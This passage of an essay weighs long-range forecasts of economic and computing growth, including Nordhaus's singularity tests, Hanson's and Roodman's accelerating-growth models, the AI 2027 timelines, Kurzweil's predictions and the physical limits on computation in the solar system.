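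Murphy then calculated what would happen if energy use leveled off while the economy kept growing by 5% a year. By 2100, activities that don't depend on energy would have to make up 98% of the economy. Food, manufacturing and energy itself would become almost free compared with everything else. Murphy found that preposterous, arguing that farmers would still have to earn a living and that a few individuals could buy all the energy if it were cheap enough.

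Economists have good answers to parts of Murphy's argument. Anyone who tried to corner the supply of a cheap necessity would drive up its price and probably lose money. Air, for example, is finite, free and even more essential than food, yet nobody has bought it all up. Some people might refuse to live in a virtual world, as Murphy expects, but the economy could still grow if life kept improving for everyone who accepted. Economists also rarely claim that growth will last for millennia. The "long run" in their models usually means a few decades. Growth might end without any shortage if people learned to change their desires and became content with what they had.

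These replies show that Murphy hasn't proved that value must stop growing when energy use does. Karnofsky accepts this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. Someone could discover an experience that people valued at 10⁸⁵ dollars, and a single person having it would make the economy large enough. To show how strange this would be, he supposes that the best second of your life was worth a year of world output, and imagines a whole year of such seconds. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having that year, the total would be about 3 × 10⁷⁸ times today's output, which 2% growth would reach in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better still.

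His main reply is that we shouldn't expect something just because it is possible. A civilization that understood value well enough to do this would probably find the best arrangement of matter fairly quickly and then stop, instead of improving by 2% every year for 10,000 years. The only positive argument for steady growth is that the trend exists, and it has existed for only about two hundred years. This seems right, and it applies equally to AI. Nobody has shown that the usefulness of computation has a ceiling, but growth could slow even without one.

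How far growth can detach from physical goods over the next century is partly a question for data. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes it in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to something when it becomes cheaper. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to everything else. If the elasticity is σ, spending on computing changes relative to other spending by a factor of

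2^(σ − 1)

With σ at 1.25, spending on computing rises by 19%, and repeated price falls let it come to dominate the economy. With σ at 0.8, spending on computing falls by 13%. Computing then becomes so cheap that further improvement hardly matters, and growth depends on whatever improves slowly. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012 and found that those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share, which implies an elasticity below one.

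That finding supports some of Murphy's doubts. At least in the 20th century, consumers didn't move most of their spending to the things that were improving fastest. If that pattern continued, it would slow growth to the pace of the slower industries but not stop it.

### Growth that speeds up

Models of very long-run history tend to predict acceleration, because the economy took thousands of years to double in ancient times and takes a few decades now. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides two million years of world output into periods of steady exponential growth. Each starts when a faster way of growing becomes possible, as farming did after hunting. To allow for gradual as well as sudden changes, he combines an old mode x and a new one y as

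(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

A large a gives an abrupt switch, and an a near zero gives a slow one. The best fit has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, but Hanson's model treats the recent doubling time of about 15 years as a stage in a half-finished transition to that rate. Farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the mode before. If the next mode did the same, the economy would double every one to three weeks. In a version from December 2000, Hanson put the possible doubling time in days and thought the history "weakly suggests" such a change within a century.

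The forecast is weak because it rests on two or three past transitions and depends on the formula used. When Hanson added the modes together, he needed four to fit the data, and the predicted doubling time for the next one ranged from 18 days to four years. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to explore whether another mode will follow. Any such mode would be brief. At two weeks per doubling, growing 10⁷⁰-fold would take 233 doublings, or about nine years, and in that time light reaches only the nearest stars.

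Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fits one continuous curve instead. His record of world output runs from 10,000 BC, when he puts it at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He lets the growth rate rise with the size of the economy. In its simplest form, without random shocks, the model for output Y is

dY/dt = a Y^(1 + b)

If b is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. If b is positive, the solution is

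Y = [ab(T − t)]^(−1/b)

which becomes infinite at the date T. Roodman plots the curve with T at 2047. Output passes $500 trillion ten years before that, $30.7 quadrillion one year before, and $1.9 quintillion with about a month to go. Those figures imply that b is about 0.56, so each doubling takes roughly a third less time than the last.

Accelerating growth follows from fairly standard economics. Suppose output equals physical inputs, such as workers and machines, multiplied by technology, and people reinvest in both. Inputs and technology each start at 1, so output is 1. If the first round of investment adds 1 to each, output rises to 4. With four times the output to invest, the second round adds 4 to each, bringing them to 6 and output to 36. The third round adds 36 to each, bringing them to 42 and output to 1,764. Output has grown 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. Most textbook models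 avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of investment.

In Roodman's simulations, output almost always became infinite, although he had hoped that adding random shocks would make this merely possible. Starting from 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He doesn't believe that output will actually become infinite, partly because new ideas take time to spread and any delay would keep output finite. He interprets the result as a sign that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and tends to shoot up or crash instead of settling down. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed.

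His own checks also give reasons for caution. Growth in the 19th century was much faster than the model predicted from earlier history, and growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicted. A 1960 paper used the same family of curves to forecast that the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026, but population growth peaked only eight years later.

The ancient figures are also partly guesses. A 1.5-fold error in the estimated population for the year 1 could change whether growth appears to speed up afterward. In a forum debate, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a modeler conceded that with data this bad, advanced mathematics may offer no more insight than a verbal argument.

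Growth accelerated for 10,000 years, but income per person in leading economies has grown steadily for the last 150. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gives a plausible explanation. For most of history, more output meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. As countries grew rich, families had fewer children, and this feedback loop weakened. AI could restore it if machines did the work of researchers, since an economy can build more machines as it grows. So forecasters shouldn't extend the historical curve as if nothing had changed, but it gives them a reason to watch whether machines can do that work.

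### Nordhaus's tests

If AI were about to cause explosive growth, economic statistics might show early signs. The Yale economist Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year and proposed six tests for whether one was approaching. In his model, machines become so good at replacing labor that nearly all income goes to their owners, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays the same.

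| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result for the United States |
|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labor | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but would reach 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, but more than a century from dominance |
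| Statistics are hiding rapid productivity growth | No |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The 80% mark matters because growth in his simulation passes 20% a year at about that point. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog about an earlier draft, also counts four of the six predictions as rejected.

The tests are useful because anyone can repeat them as new statistics arrive, but the results are old. Nordhaus's data end around 2015, before the current AI boom. He also dated the two positive signs by extending their past growth, although a singularity would involve acceleration. Readers disagreed about how much weight to give the tests in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, another forum discussion. One thought that economic evidence alone put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but still left a meaningful chance of one soon. The same reader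 thought Roodman's dates should be at least 20 to 40 years later, because periods of slow growth tend to persist. The tests seem best at showing that no explosion had begun by 2015, and are much less informative about what happens once AI can do most kinds of work.

### Models that look decades ahead

Forecasters who specialize in AI usually stop well short of centuries. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. One of the models behind it extrapolated METR's time horizons and allowed for each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before. If the doublings speed up this way, the time horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, as Roodman's curve does. If the first doubling takes four months, all the others follow within 40 months of the start.

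The model had no ceiling to prevent this. The forecasters used it only to estimate when AI would match the best human programmers, so they could ignore the curve after that point. This was reasonable for a forecast of a few years, but critics pointed out that the estimate depended heavily on the assumed speedup, which the data barely supported.

In December 2025 the group released a more detailed model that tracks the inputs to AI research, including computing power, human researchers and the AI systems that assist them. In the model, growth in computing power slows as money and chip production become harder to expand, and new ideas also become harder to find. AI takes over coding first, and later the judgment about which experiments to run. The group then expected fully automated coding around the start of the 2030s, about three years later than it had before.

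A revision like that is a strength of the approach. If the forecast is wrong, people will know within a few years and can look for the assumption that failed. But no one could set the model's inputs for the year 2500, such as how many chips people will want and what they will use instead of chips.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Researchers know little about how accurate long-range forecasts are. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found few that could settle the question. Most old forecasts were too vague to score, and few gave probabilities.

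Kurzweil is an exception because he has made many predictions with specific dates. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), in 2010 he rated his own accuracy at 86%, while some independent estimates were much lower. Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge the predictions Kurzweil had made in 1999. Their verdicts on those about 2009 were split roughly evenly between right and wrong, but they judged more than half of those about 2019 to be clearly false. Such scores depend on how bold the predictions are, so they can't be compared directly between forecasters. But Kurzweil's accuracy fell as he looked further ahead, even within 20 years.

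The early forecasts of humanity's energy use can now be checked against 60 years of data. Kardashev's 1% annual growth would have taken the world from 4 terawatts in 1964 to a little over 7 in 2024, when the real figure was about 20. Von Hoerner's 7% gave a figure 12 times too high. Both rates seemed sensible at the time, but they led to forecasts for 2024 that differed by a factor of more than 30.

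### Testing a forecast for the solar system

The more careful forecasters change method as they look further ahead. For the next few years, they extend the trend and put error bands around it. Over decades, they model the causes of growth, because spending, factories and research can each slow for a different reason. For later centuries, they have only physical limits, which can show that a future is impossible but not that it will happen.

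Kurzweil's claim that computing will reach the solar system's limits early in the 22nd century is specific enough to test in this way. If the date is 2110, and AI now runs on 30 gigawatts and performs 3 × 10²² FLOP/s, reaching 10⁷⁰ calculations per second would take 3.7-fold growth a year for 84 years, and reaching 10⁸⁰ would take 4.8-fold growth. Kaplan's rule allows extrapolation only to about 2029. If total capacity grew until then at the 2.5-fold annual rate of recent chip sales, it would rise 16-fold, a little over one of the 48 or more orders of magnitude that the claim requires.

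Over the following decades, the claim depends on industry. Going from 30 gigawatts to the Sun's whole output takes about 53 doublings, so power use would have to double every 19 months until 2110. Companies buying chips with a fixed share of the world's income couldn't do that. Factories that build copies of themselves might, if they worked as fast as Forethought expects. If they started now and doubled every year, they would reach the Sun's output around 2080. If they doubled only as fast as robot production does today, they would reach it in the 2180s, and if they doubled as fast as TSMC's wafer production, around 2500. Each year of delay in building the first such factory makes all these dates a year later.

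Physical limits allow a computer that uses a star's whole output, but they are strong evidence against Kurzweil's totals. At room temperature, the Sun's output could power about 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second. A machine doing 10⁷⁰ calculations a second on that power could therefore erase a bit only about once in every 10²³ calculations. Kurzweil recognizes that this would take reversible computing, but no one knows how to make reversible computing anywhere near that reliable.

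The figure of 10⁸⁰ is less plausible. It assumes that all the matter in the solar system, including the Sun, computes at nearly the speed of Lloyd's ultimate laptop. Lloyd calculated that correcting the errors in one kilogram of such a computer could take more power than the Sun gives off. Ordinary irreversible computing powered by the Sun's output is limited to about 10⁴⁶ FLOP/s, which is more than 10²³ times today's capacity. On the industrial assumptions above, AI might reach that limit between the 2080s and the 2500s, or never.

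The speed of light rules out the 300-year date for filling the universe, whatever one assumes about factories or chips. Light needs about 75,000 years to reach the far side of our own galaxy.
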